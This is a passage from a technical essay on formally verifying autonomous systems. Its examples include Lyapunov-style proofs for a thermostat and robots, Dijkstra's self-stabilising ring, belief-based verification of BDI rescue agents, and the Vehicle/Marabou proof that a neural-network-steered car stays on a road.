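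1. **Invariants.** Each automaton state q gets a condition I_q on the closed loop. If the automaton can start in q, then I_q is true at the start. If I_q is true and the loop takes a step that moves the automaton from q to q′, then I_q′ is true afterwards.
2. **Lyapunov functions.** Each automaton state also gets a function V_q that assigns the loop's state a number, never below 0. A step from a bad state must lower this number by at least a fixed amount δ > 0. A step from a stable state must not raise it. Steps from recurrent states can do anything to it.
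3. **Timing functions.** If there are deadlines, a further function gives an upper limit on the time remaining. It starts no higher than the deadline and falls at least as fast as time passes.

Suppose that after some moment, a run never visits a recurrent state. From then on, the number never rises, and every step from a bad state lowers it by at least δ. Since the number cannot go below 0, only finitely many such steps can occur, and the automaton eventually stays in the stable states. The number can be real-valued because the fixed amount δ rules out an endless series of ever-smaller decreases. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is a minimum rate of decrease.

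For systems that change in discrete steps, Zhang proved that the method is also complete, meaning that if the closed loop meets the requirement, suitable invariants and functions exist. If the system also has finitely many states, a program can find these invariants and functions. Zhang wrote such a program and used it to verify that a lift responds in time. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. For systems that mix continuous and discrete change, as most robots do, Zhang wrote that the method "has no practical use yet". Someone has to invent the functions, and researchers now often use neural networks for this.

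### The thermostat in numbers

Mackworth and Zhang's thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is more than C degrees below the target and off when it is more than C degrees above. In between, it leaves the furnace as it is. The room warms at a constant rate k while the furnace is on and cools at a constant rate m while it is off. The error, the difference between the actual and desired temperatures, must eventually stay below some tolerance ε. They state that this requires C < ε but give no proof for the example, though the recipe can be used to construct one.

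Let the target be 20 degrees and C be 0.5. The room starts at 15 degrees with the furnace on. It warms by 0.5 degrees a minute when the furnace is on and cools by 0.2 degrees a minute when it is off. Let G be the condition that the temperature is between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, which satisfies any tolerance above 0.5. The automaton is in its stable state when G holds and in its bad state otherwise.

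The invariant for the bad state is that the furnace is on if the room is too cold and off if the room is too hot. The invariant for the stable state is that the temperature is in the band. The temperature cannot leave the band, because the furnace switches off at the upper edge and on at the lower one.

The temperature's distance from the band works as a Lyapunov function. It starts at 4.5, falls by 0.5 a minute while the room is too cold, and stays at 0 once the room is in the band. If the room starts too hot, the distance falls by 0.2 a minute, so 0.2 can serve as the minimum rate. The error itself doesn't work because a Lyapunov function must not rise in a stable state, and the error repeatedly rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back as the temperature swings between the edges of the band.

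The timing function is the distance divided by the rate. The room enters the band after 4.5/0.5 = 9 minutes. From 25 degrees, it would take 4.5/0.2 = 22.5 minutes. Once in the band, the room repeatedly warms from one edge to the other in 2 minutes and cools back in 5.

The proof assumes that the furnace switches instantly. If it responds 2 minutes late, the room keeps warming after it reaches 20.5 degrees, up to 21.5, and keeps cooling after it reaches 19.5, down to 19.1. The largest error is now 1.5 degrees, and the old invariant is false because a room at 20.5 degrees with the furnace on leaves the band. A new proof would need a wider band and a state that also records how long ago the thermostat sent its signal. The condition C < ε becomes C + 2k < ε.

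### For good, or again and again

Suppose the tenants want the error to stay below 1 degree. With the delay, the temperature is at or above 21 degrees for 3.5 minutes of every 16.8-minute cycle. The thermostat therefore fails the requirement ◇□G, that the room eventually stays near the target for good. It meets the weaker requirement □◇G, that the room always returns to near the target. The weaker requirement alone doesn't guarantee much comfort, because a room that is near the target for only one minute a year would also meet it. A deadline for each return would prevent such long gaps.

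For other agents, the weaker requirement is the right one. Zhang and Mackworth's 1992 paper describes a robot that has to travel east across a plane with T-shaped walls on it. It cannot move east all the time, so the requirement is that it moves east again and again. It follows three rules:

- If nothing blocks the way east, go east.
- If a wall blocks the way east, go north until the way east is clear or another part of the wall blocks the way north.
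- In the latter case, go south until the way east is clear.

"Moving east" is a recurrent state, so the proof only has to show that the robot cannot be blocked forever. The measure is a pair of numbers in dictionary order. While the robot is heading north, the pair is (1, distance to the wall's north end). Once it has turned south, the pair is (0, distance to the wall's south end). Every blocked step lowers the pair, and since the walls have a maximum length, the robot must eventually get past. The proof depends on that maximum length and on the shape of the walls. An endless wall would keep the robot going north forever. A cup-shaped wall that opens to the west could trap it in the southern corner, because the robot doesn't turn north until the way east is clear.

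### "No matter how disturbed"

Mackworth and Zhang explain that, under the stronger requirement, the system will enter the neighbourhood of its target and remain there "no matter how disturbed". The table shows tests of this on the thermostat without the delay. In the first three rows, a draught instantly cools the room to 12 degrees. In the last row, an open window removes an extra 0.6 degrees a minute.

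| Disturbance | In the band for good | In the band again and again |
|---|---|---|
| One draught | True, from 15 minutes after it | True |
| A draught every hour | False | True |
| A draught every 10 minutes | False | False |
| A window that stays open | False | False |

The phrase is correct for disturbances that end without changing the thermostat, the furnace or the room's rates of heating and cooling. The proof works for every starting temperature, so it applies again from the moment the last draught ends. If draughts continue forever, the room cannot "remain" near the target. The open window breaks the model because the room now cools by 0.1 degrees a minute with the furnace on, so the distance from the band rises when it should fall.

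### What the soccer robot's guarantee covers

In 1992, Mackworth proposed robot soccer as a research challenge, and his laboratory built several robots for it. One of them, Spinoza, had a movable camera on top and a stereo camera in its base. Its task was to repeatedly find a ball, follow it, drive up to it and kick it, while staying on the field, avoiding obstacles and not accelerating too fast. This task also calls for the weaker kind of requirement, because each successful kick sends the ball away again.

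Mackworth and Zhang write that a controller for this task can be specified as several constraints with different priorities. They say the controller is guaranteed to meet its specification if the designer has "adequately modelled" the dynamics of Spinoza and the ball. The paper doesn't show that this condition holds, and it reports no measurements of how well Spinoza met it. It also gives no equations for the ball, and no invariant or Lyapunov function for the chase.

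The distance between Spinoza and the ball can serve as the Lyapunov function. If Spinoza drives straight after the ball at 1 metre per second and the ball rolls away at 0.6 metres per second, the distance falls by 0.4 metres per second, and a gap of 2 metres closes in 5 seconds. If the ball rolls away at 1.5 metres per second, the gap grows. A proof of convergence therefore needs an assumption about the ball's speed, and in a match it would also need one about opponents who kick the ball.

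A proof about the robot also needs assumptions about how it moves. Zhang modelled the laboratory's radio-controlled soccer cars with equations in which a car of length L and steering angle α turns in a circle of radius L/tan α. For a 20-centimetre car with its wheels at 30 degrees, the radius is about 35 centimetres. The equations leave out skidding, so if the tyres slip and the circle becomes wider, a proof based on them no longer describes the car on the field.

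The laboratory also built controllers for a complete team of simulated players. Mackworth and Zhang take the soccer experiments as evidence that their framework is clean and practical for designing robots. The experiments support the modelling method, but they do not prove that the players always reach the ball.

### Dijkstra's ring

Convergence also matters for systems made only of discrete parts. *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1974) considers machines that have to take turns although none has access to the state of the whole system. A machine whose turn it is has a *privilege*, such as the right to use a shared printer. The *legitimate* states are those in which exactly one machine has a privilege. The system is *self-stabilising* if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves from any initial state, whichever privileged machine moves at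 each step. An imaginary scheduler, which Dijkstra called a daemon, chooses which one moves, and its choices may be adversarial.

In Dijkstra's simplest solution, machines 0 to N are arranged in a ring. Each holds a number from 0 to K − 1, where K is greater than N, and can read the number of its left-hand neighbour. Machine 0's left-hand neighbour is machine N.

- Machine 0 has a privilege if its number *equals* its neighbour's. Its move is to add 1, going back to 0 after K − 1.
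- Every other machine has a privilege if its number *differs* from its neighbour's. Its move is to copy that number.

Here is a run with four machines and K = 4, from a state in which every machine has a privilege:

| Machine that moves | Numbers of machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a privilege |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
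| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

From the fifth row on, a single privilege travels round the ring.

*Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1973) contains a proof, which Dijkstra's 1974 paper left to the reader. It first shows that at least one machine always has a privilege. If machines 1 to N have none, all the numbers are equal, which gives machine 0 a privilege. A machine that moves loses its own privilege and can pass one only to its right-hand neighbour, so the number of privileges never rises. Once there is exactly one privilege, this remains true after every step. The property that no step leads out of the legitimate states is called *closure*.

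*Convergence* takes more work, because the number of privileges can stay the same for several moves, as it does in the second to fourth rows. Two facts settle the matter when K is greater than N:

- **Machine 0 always gets another turn.** Count how many moves each privilege of machines 1 to N needs to pass machine N, and add these up. Every move by one of these machines lowers the total. With four machines, the total is at most 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so they can make at most six moves before machine 0 has to move.
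- **Machine 0 eventually holds a number that no other machine has.** Machines 1 to N hold at most N different numbers, so at least one of the K numbers is missing among them. In the example it is 3. The other machines only copy, so the missing number can enter the ring only through machine 0, which reaches it by counting. Machine 0 then has to wait until machine N holds the same number. By that time, every machine in between has copied it, all the numbers are equal, and the state is legitimate.

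The full progress measure is again a pair in dictionary order. The first part is how many more times machine 0 must count to reach the missing number, and the second is the total from the first fact. For four machines, this gives a limit of 3 + 4 × 6 = 27 moves, whatever the daemon chooses.

One machine has to differ from the rest. Dijkstra showed that a ring of identical machines can fail if their number is not prime. Suppose four identical machines start with the numbers a, b, a, b, and the daemon always picks opposite machines one after the other. Opposite machines have the same neighbours and make the same change, so the ring is symmetrical again after each pair of moves. Privileges therefore come in pairs, and the ring never settles into having just one.

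Arora and Gouda (1993), in *Closure and Convergence*, turned the two conditions into a general definition of fault tolerance. It uses a set S of legitimate states and a larger set T of states that faults can cause. The system's steps never lead out of S, neither its steps nor the faults lead out of T, and every run from T reaches S once the faults stop. In Dijkstra's ring, T contains all states. Unlike the phrase "no matter how disturbed", this definition requires a designer to specify which disturbances the system can recover from.

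*Computer Science 425 Distributed Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, notes that self-stabilisation gives fault tolerance only if the average time between failures is much longer than the average time to recover. The slides also assume that failures change the data but not the program code. Until the ring recovers, two machines may both have the right to use the printer, so a system that must never allow this needs a separate proof of safety.

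## A search-and-rescue robot: verifying beliefs and choices instead of outcomes

Every proof so far has used a model of the environment in which, for example, cans stay still or a room warms at a constant rate. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, object that no model of the real world is precise, so nobody can say for certain what an agent's action will do. They propose verifying the agent's choices instead. The requirement □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", becomes □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". Similarly, ◇good becomes ◇B good. Such a proof shows that the agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad, and that it always tries to reach its goals.

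They also appeal to how we judge people. We call a pilot safe if they consider all the available information and competently make the safest decision, even when something unforeseeable then causes an accident. Aircraft safety assessments usually just assume that pilots behave this way, but we can check whether an agent's program does. Fisher and colleagues add that a robot that knowingly causes danger may be worse than one that does so by accident, and a proof about outcomes alone cannot distinguish the two.

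The earlier proofs establish only that the outcome follows if the environment behaves in a certain way, so the objection about imprecise models is weaker than it looks. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives a better version of the objection. People who model the agent and its surroundings together often bury their assumptions deep in the model, where users and even the modellers may overlook them. If we first prove what the agent does by itself, we have to add each assumption about the world afterwards, as a visible premise. Rely conditions also make assumptions visible, but they enter the proof from the start.

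### A program with beliefs, goals and intentions

The method is designed for *BDI agents*, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is an entry in the agent's database and may be wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing. The programmer writes plans, each with a trigger (such as a new goal), a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs) and a list of steps. A step can perform an action, or add or remove a belief or goal.

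Dennis and colleagues wrote a small rescue robot in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. After an earthquake, the robot searches a grid of squares for a buried person, whom it can detect only from the same square. Its goal is to reach a state in which it believes it can leave. It works as follows:

- At the start, it picks an unchecked square and moves there.
- If it sees nobody, it records the square as empty and moves to another unchecked one.
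- If it sees a person, it records "found", sends the position to a second robot that lifts rubble, and can leave.
- If it has recorded every square as empty, it can leave.

### Searching every run of the program

*Model checking* exhaustively searches the states that a model can reach to find out whether any run violates a given property. Normally someone has to write the model first, but Dennis and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder, which runs the agent's actual program on a modified Java virtual machine. The machine can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different branch. If it finds a violation, it reports the run that led to it.

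The search still needs a substitute for the robot's sensors. Dennis and colleagues listed the perceptions that could affect the program, which here are seeing a person or not, and supplied them at random. The tool follows both branches of every random choice. Suppose the robot visits the squares of a 3 × 3 grid in a fixed order and looks once in each. The tool then searches ten runs, one for each square where the robot could see a person and one where it never sees anyone. These runs include sensor errors because the perceptions don't depend on where a person really is.

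The tool verified two properties in this environment:

1. Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty.
2. If the robot never believes it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares, it eventually believes it is there.

The second is a progress property. The program contains a progress measure for it, the number of squares not yet recorded as empty, which starts at 9 and falls by 1 each time the robot looks around and sees nobody. The measure works for a grid of any finite size. The search doesn't need a progress measure, but its result covers only the 3 × 3 grid.

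### From "believes it has found" to "has found"

Neither property guarantees a rescue. The program records the robot's arrival in a square just before it sends the command to move, so a robot with jammed wheels could satisfy both properties, recording visits to all nine squares without leaving the first.

To prove that the robot finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three premises:

- **Sensors:** the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
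- **Motors:** the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- **Person:** the person stays in one square of the grid throughout.

The proof resembles the one for the robot that looks for a bottle. Suppose the robot never believes it sees a person. By property 2, it eventually believes it is in the person's square, and by the motor premise it really is there. By the sensor premise, it then believes it sees a person, which contradicts the supposition. So at some point the robot believes it sees a person, and by the sensor premise it is right.

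An automatic theorem prover confirmed this argument for the 3 × 3 grid. The guarantee covers a grid of that size, with a person who stays still and a robot whose sensors and motors work perfectly.

The premise about the person is easy to miss, but Dennis and colleagues state it explicitly and point out that the proof fails without it. Fisher and colleagues write that accurate sensors and working motors are enough to prove that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. But suppose the person lies in the last unchecked corner and crawls into a square that the robot has already recorded as empty. The robot then checks the corner, sees nobody and leaves without finding the person, even though its sensors and motors worked perfectly.

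Strictly speaking, the motor premise also requires the robot to move instantly. The premise has to be true at every moment, but the program records the robot's arrival before the robot sets off, so the belief that it has arrived is false during the drive. A more realistic program would wait for a position sensor to report the arrival.

### What we gain by checking choices

Because the first step needs no model of rubble or wheels, it can start as soon as the agent's program exists. It can also find mistakes that tests miss. Dennis and colleagues applied it to a program for satellites that fly in formation, which had already been tested in simulation and on hardware. Through model checking, they found cases that the program did not handle, such as a thruster reporting another fault after the agent had repaired it, and added plans for them.

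The method also suits rules about conduct. Under the British Rules of the Air, for example, an aircraft must not taxi at an airfield without permission. Fisher and colleagues verified that their agent for an unmanned aircraft never believes it is taxiing unless it believes it has clearance, which is close to what a regulator would want to know about a pilot.

Explicit beliefs also help explain why an agent acted as it did. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for this, using the example of a rover in a nuclear waste store. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the system can trace the choice from a sensor reading to the belief that an obstacle blocked the way, and then to the new plan. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain place, the system would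 try out the instruction internally and report which rule stopped it. An invariant of the closed loop can show that a rover never hits a drum, but it doesn't explain why the rover took a particular detour.

### What it costs

Random perceptions quickly increase the number of states to check. With no thruster faults, one check of the satellite program covered 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, a check of a different property covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour and 19 minutes. For a stronger result, Dennis and colleagues let only one thruster fail, because the full search would have been too large. They limited the search further by letting perceptions change only when the agent acted, so the "unrestricted" environment was restricted in practice.

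The greater drawback is that a belief can be justified but wrong. Loos and colleagues proved that a car avoids collisions if it follows certain rules, one of which lets it accelerate only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front. Dennis and colleagues then verified that their cruise-control agent accelerates only when it *believes* the distance is safe. The agent therefore follows that rule if its belief is correct. But the programmer who calculates the safe distance might leave out how far the car travels before it reacts. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1 second, the calculated distance would then be at least 30 metres too short. The agent would still accelerate only when it believes this is safe, so it would pass the check, but it could crash.

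An agent with no beliefs about danger would also pass a check that it never chooses an option it believes is dangerous. The formula □B¬bad is stricter, since it requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is a weaker condition because an agent with an empty database satisfies it without satisfying the formula.

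In one version of the rescue scenario, the lifting robot keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. The sensors might never report this, so Dennis and colleagues could not prove even that the robot would eventually believe the person was free. They proved instead that once the robot believes it knows where the person is, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. To prove more, they had to assume that this intention always leads the robot to believe the rubble is clear.

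Fisher and colleagues accept the need to analyse how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are, but leave this to other methods. That analysis requires a description of how the world produces the agent's perceptions, which is part of the environment model they hoped to avoid. Their approach postpones the model and makes its role clearer, but finding out whether the person gets rescued still requires one.

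### Why the beliefs have to be readable

The model checker determines whether a Gwendolen agent believes something by looking in the agent's database or drawing a simple inference from what is there. The guards on the agent's plans then determine how its beliefs affect its actions. A neural network that turns camera images into steering commands has no such database or guards. It contains only numbers, none of which is labelled as a belief such as "there is a person in this square".

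Researchers can estimate what a network represents, but the estimate does not show that the network acts on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that move through grid worlds described in text. It estimated the models' beliefs both from their reports and from their internal activity, and found that individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in which action a model preferred. So even if we knew such a model's beliefs perfectly, we might not be able to predict what it will do. A proof can instead treat the model as a black box and cover every action it might choose.

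### Belief-based agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses BDI agents to supervise less transparent software. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a Gwendolen agent to the ordinary navigation software of a nuclear-inspection robot. The agent has a single plan. When it believes an obstacle is too close (within 5 centimetres), it orders the robot to stop and records that the robot has stopped. Another component then replaces all driving commands with commands for zero speed.

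Benjumea and colleagues used model checking to verify that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. This establishes very little about the robot, because the plan adds the belief that it has stopped whether or not the brakes work. The original requirement was to stop *immediately*, but the model checker cannot express deadlines, and at half a metre per second the robot would cover the 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The random environment printed in the paper also supplies the perception "stopped" but never "too close". In such an environment, the agent would never believe it was too close, so the property would be true even if the plan never ran.

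The evidence about outcomes comes from laboratory tests and a separate proof. In the tests, Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They also proved that a simplified model of the component that replaces driving commands outputs zero speed whenever the agent has requested a stop. They acknowledge that the guarantee for the agent mainly concerns its internal decisions and does not account for perception errors, delayed messages or faulty actuators. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) instead combines a similar robot's navigation, safety and driving controllers into one closed-loop model.

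Modelling the environment, the original difficulty, is still listed as a central challenge in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop in which Fisher and Dennis took part. The report also describes a trade-off between agents with explicit rules, which are often easier to verify, and learned systems, which usually scale better. One suggested design combines the two by having a BDI agent intercept unsafe actions by a learned controller.

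*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the same vocabulary to language-model agents. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its plans and its requests to outside software. The language model may propose beliefs and plans, but the surrounding program uses explicit rules to accept or reject them. A model checker could examine these rules much as it examines Gwendolen plans, though the agent's beliefs could still be false.

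Other designs keep fewer of the features that made the method work. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a system whose beliefs are ordinary sentences. A learned model determines whether these sentences satisfy a plan's guard. People can read the beliefs easily, but a proof about the agent's choices must also cover the learned model's outputs.

*astra-langchain4j* (2026) reports that few researchers have built language models into traditional BDI toolkits so far. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) bases the choice of verification method on whether an agent's plan is a sequence of actions and observations, a graph of permitted steps, or program code. A checker can examine all three without knowing what the language model believes.

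## A neural network steering a car: one invariant, one bound on the network

A proof can cover the effects of a neural network's outputs even though the network has no plans or beliefs that a model checker could read. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2024) proves that a car steered by a neural network never leaves a straight road. Nearly all of the proof is about the car and the wind. It needs only one fact about the network, an inequality that relates its inputs to its output.

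They built the tool Vehicle for such proofs. It connects software for training networks, verifying them and checking mathematical proofs. Vehicle's tutorial *Exporting to Agda* points out that staying on the road is a property of the whole closed loop.

### The car and the wind

The road is 6 metres wide, so the car is on it as long as its position p, measured sideways from the centre line, is between −3 and 3. The state also records the car's own sideways velocity v, the speed w of a crosswind, and the latest sensor reading s. In each step, four things happen:

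1. The wind changes by some amount d, so w′ = w + d.
2. The car moves sideways, so p′ = p + v + w′.
3. The sensor measures the new position with some error e′, so s′ = p′ + e′.
4. The network receives the new and the previous reading and outputs a change in velocity, so v′ = v + controller(s′, s).

The environment assumption is that the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Within these limits, the wind and the sensor error can take any values, including the worst case. All four numbers start at 0.

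### The proof in full

The condition |p| ≤ 3 is not an invariant by itself. A car at 2.9 metres that is moving outwards at 1 metre per step satisfies it and is off the road one step later. In an earlier paper also titled *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) mention only that the proof needs "a suitable inductive hypothesis". One that works is

|p + v + w| < 2.

The sum p + v + w is the car's next position if the wind stays the same. Keeping it below 2 leaves 1 metre for a change in the wind. The full invariant also requires that |p| ≤ 3 and that the latest reading s is within 0.25 of p. The invariant holds at the start. Suppose it holds now and the loop takes one step.

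**The car stays on the road.** The new position is p′ = (p + v + w) + d. We have |p + v + w| < 2 and |d| ≤ 1, so |p′| < 3.

Both positions are within 3 metres of the centre line and each reading is wrong by at most 0.25, so the readings s and s′ are between −3.25 and 3.25.

**The invariant is true again.** The new sum is p′ + v′ + w′, which equals p′ + v + w′ + controller(s′, s). From the second equation of the model, v + w′ = p′ − p. The new sum is therefore

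2p′ − p + controller(s′, s).

The network has no access to the true positions, so we replace them with readings, using p′ = s′ − e′ and p = s − e, where e is the error in the previous reading:

[controller(s′, s) + 2s′ − s] − 2e′ + e.

The new error counts twice and the old one once, so together they add at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the expression in square brackets is below 1.25 in size, the new sum is below 2, and the invariant holds at the next step and every step after it.

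This leaves one requirement for the network. For all readings x (new) and y (previous) between −3.25 and 3.25,

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The inequality requires the network's output to differ from the ideal correction by less than 1.25. Suppose the previous reading, y, was 0.5 and the new one, x, is 1. The car seems to be drifting outwards by 0.5 per step, so without a correction it will be at 1.5 next. The ideal correction is therefore −1.5, or y − 2x in general, and the network may output anything between −2.75 and −0.25.

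### A slightly worse sensor

If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3, the error terms add up to 0.9 instead of 0.75. The new sum is then only known to be below 1.25 + 0.9 = 2.15, so the next gust could take the car to 3.15 metres. The readings can also reach 3.3, where the inequality does not constrain the network.

Some networks that satisfy the inequality do leave the road. For example, one always steers 1.24 too far to one side, so that controller(x, y) = y − 2x + 1.24. The sensor reads too high in step 1 and too low in step 2, each time by the largest permitted error, and a gust arrives in step 3.

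| Step | Wind change | Position (error 0.25) | p + v + w (error 0.25) | Position (error 0.3) | p + v + w (error 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.99 | 0.64 | 2.14 |
| 3 | +1 | 2.99 | – | 3.14 | – |

With the better sensor the car stays on the road by a centimetre, and with the worse one it leaves by 14.

We can repair the proof by placing a stricter requirement on the network. For a sensor error of at most ε, the bound of 1.25 becomes 2 − 3ε, and the inequality must cover readings up to 3 + ε. For ε = 0.3, the network's output must differ from the ideal correction by less than 1.1. A network that always outputs y − 2x would meet this requirement and keep the car within 1.9 metres of the centre. At ε = ⅔ the bound reaches zero, so this proof can't work for any network.

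### How a verifier checks the inequality

Testing cannot establish the inequality, because there are infinitely many pairs of readings. Vehicle instead uses Marabou, a *neural network verifier*, which searches for a violation by analyzing the network's arithmetic. Vehicle gives Marabou two queries, one for outputs that are too high and one for outputs that are too low. If neither has a solution, the inequality is true for every pair of readings in the range.

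The search is possible because many networks consist of simple parts. A common unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we assume one of the two cases for each unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether these have a solution that violates the inequality. Trying every combination of cases would take too long, so verifiers split a unit into its two cases only when they have to, and discard whole groups of combinations at once.

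Other verifiers are faster but less exact. They calculate a range for each unit and pass the ranges through the network, which loses information about how units depend on each other. If two units always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the ranges show only that it is between −1 and 1. Such a verifier may therefore fail to prove a true inequality. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou partly because the range-based verifiers could not handle conditions that mix inputs and outputs, as this one does.

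Their network had three layers and over 20,000 units, which they admit is "complete overkill" for this problem, since the formula y − 2x solves it. They chose the size to show that the method scales. A more realistic car would have further goals, such as passing through certain points on the road. Its network would need more inputs, but the theorem about staying on the road would be the same.

The surrounding program rescales the readings from metres, in the range −4 to 4, to the range 0 to 1 before passing them to the network, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. In these units, the query for outputs that are too low is to find inputs x₀ and x₁ and an output y₀ with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting such queries to a proof in metres the *embedding gap*. Vehicle lets an engineer write the inequality once, in metres, and translates it for the training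 software, the verifier and the proof. Otherwise, the engineer would have to write the requirement three times and trust that all three versions meant the same. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle also converts it back into a pair of readings in metres.

### Training a network to pass

A network trained only on examples of good driving is unlikely to satisfy the inequality everywhere. Vehicle can turn the inequality into a *loss function*, a number that training tries to reduce. One way is to penalise the network by the amount it exceeds the bound. For the readings 1 and 0.5, an output of 0.2 gives |0.2 + 1.5| = 1.7, which exceeds the bound by 0.45, the penalty. An output of −1 gives no penalty. Training computes these penalties for many sampled pairs of readings and adjusts the network's weights to lower them.

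This makes a pass more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since the network may still break the bound at a pair of readings between the samples. Only the verifier, run afterwards, can rule that out.

### Into the proof assistant

The argument about the car and the wind is short enough to check by hand, but Daggitt and colleagues wrote it in Agda, a *proof assistant* (a program that checks every step of a human-written proof). They proved that the car stays on the road with every controller that satisfies the inequality.

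Agda cannot easily represent the network, and earlier proofs in proof assistants had managed networks of only 10 or 20 units. Vehicle therefore generates a short Agda file that declares a function called "controller" without defining it, and states that it satisfies the inequality. When Agda checks this statement, it calls Vehicle, which looks up Marabou's stored result. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does. If someone has replaced the network since the last verification, the check in Agda fails. Otherwise, Agda can recheck the proof within moments without repeating the verification, which can take hours or days for a large network.

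The conclusion depends on Marabou and Vehicle as well as on Agda. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the versions of the inequality used for training and verification agree with the original, but not that the version exported to Agda does. They also note that verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them, and that this mismatch has caused wrong verification results. Proving a bound slightly tighter than 1.25 would allow for rounding only if someone also showed how large the rounding errors can get.

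### Proofs that survive retraining

The Agda proof covers every controller that satisfies the inequality. When engineers retrain the network on new data, the whole guarantee still holds if the new network passes the verifier, and the argument about the wind doesn't have to change. If the new network fails, the engineers get a pair of readings at which it breaks the bound, and they can keep using the old network in the meantime.

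Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, asked when an agent can skip the new check. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human. The agents' plans are finite-state automata, which list the actions an agent may take in each state and the state that follows. When an agent changes its plan while working, a model checker determines whether the new plan still has the required properties.

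In Gordon's example, a rover on another planet brings samples to a lander, which sends data to Earth. A second rover collects the samples further away and hands them to the first. Model checking had confirmed two properties:

- The first rover never delivers samples while the lander is transmitting.
- Whenever the far rover hands over samples, the lander eventually receives a delivery.

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. The new plan needs no new check, because deleting an action only removes some of the action sequences the plan permits. The model checker has already covered every sequence that remains, and the lander always has something to do because it can still pause or receive.

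Changes that permit new sequences can break a property, so Gordon developed algorithms that recheck only what such a change affects. One was up to half a billion times faster than checking the plan from scratch, which matters for an agent that has to react quickly.

Retraining a network is rarely like deleting an action, because it usually changes many weights at once and shifts the output for almost every pair of readings. Vehicle therefore runs the verifier again each time. A rule like Gordon's is possible if the network satisfies the inequality with room to spare. If a verifier has shown that the network misses the ideal correction by less than 1, any retraining that changes every output in the range by at most 0.25 preserves the inequality. But showing that no output has changed by more than that also requires a verifier.

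For this car, a shield would avoid the problem. A few lines of ordinary code could keep the network's output within 1.24 of y − 2x, and the proof would then hold for any network, even an untrained one. The advantage of verifying the network itself is that nothing has to override it while it drives.

Vehicle's advantage over Gordon's approach is that it has to recheck only the network, however complicated the proof about the network's surroundings is. Gordon's agents must recheck the joint plan of all agents, and the number of states in that plan grows exponentially with the number of agents.

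### Never leaving the road, never arriving

The theorem is a safety property, so a car that never reaches a destination still satisfies it. The model does not record how far the car has travelled along the road.

The car need not return to the centre line either. In steady wind and with a perfect sensor, the network that always steers 1.24 too far takes the car to 1.24 metres from the centre and keeps it there forever.

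An older version of the problem does include convergence. Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore introduced it in 1990 with a simple hand-written controller, for a car that moves in whole units and has no sensor errors. In a tutorial for its theorem prover, the company Imandra proves two results about that controller. The car never strays more than 3 units from the centre line, and if the wind stays constant for at least four steps, the car returns to the line and stays there until the wind changes. The invariant lists 13 permitted combinations of p and v + w. In all of them, p + v + w is between −2 and 2, so the invariant is nearly the same as the network's. Proving the second result requires an exact description of what the controller does, and a bound on how far it may miss the ideal correction is not enough.

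Daggitt and colleagues also let both the wind and the car's sideways velocity grow without limit. If the wind strengthens by 1 in each of 100 steps, the car needs a sideways velocity of about 100 to counter it, which no real car could reach. If this velocity were limited, the network could not always make the corrections the proof relies on, and the wind could blow the car off the road.

The sensor is harder to deal with. The network receives the car's position as a number, but a real car would have to work it out from something like a camera image, probably with another neural network. The assumption that readings are never wrong by more than 0.25 would then be a claim about that second network. To verify it, someone would have to define mathematically which images show a road from, say, 1 metre left of centre, in all weather and lighting. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method is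 not easy to apply to computer vision for this reason, and cite work that gives statistical guarantees for such sensors.

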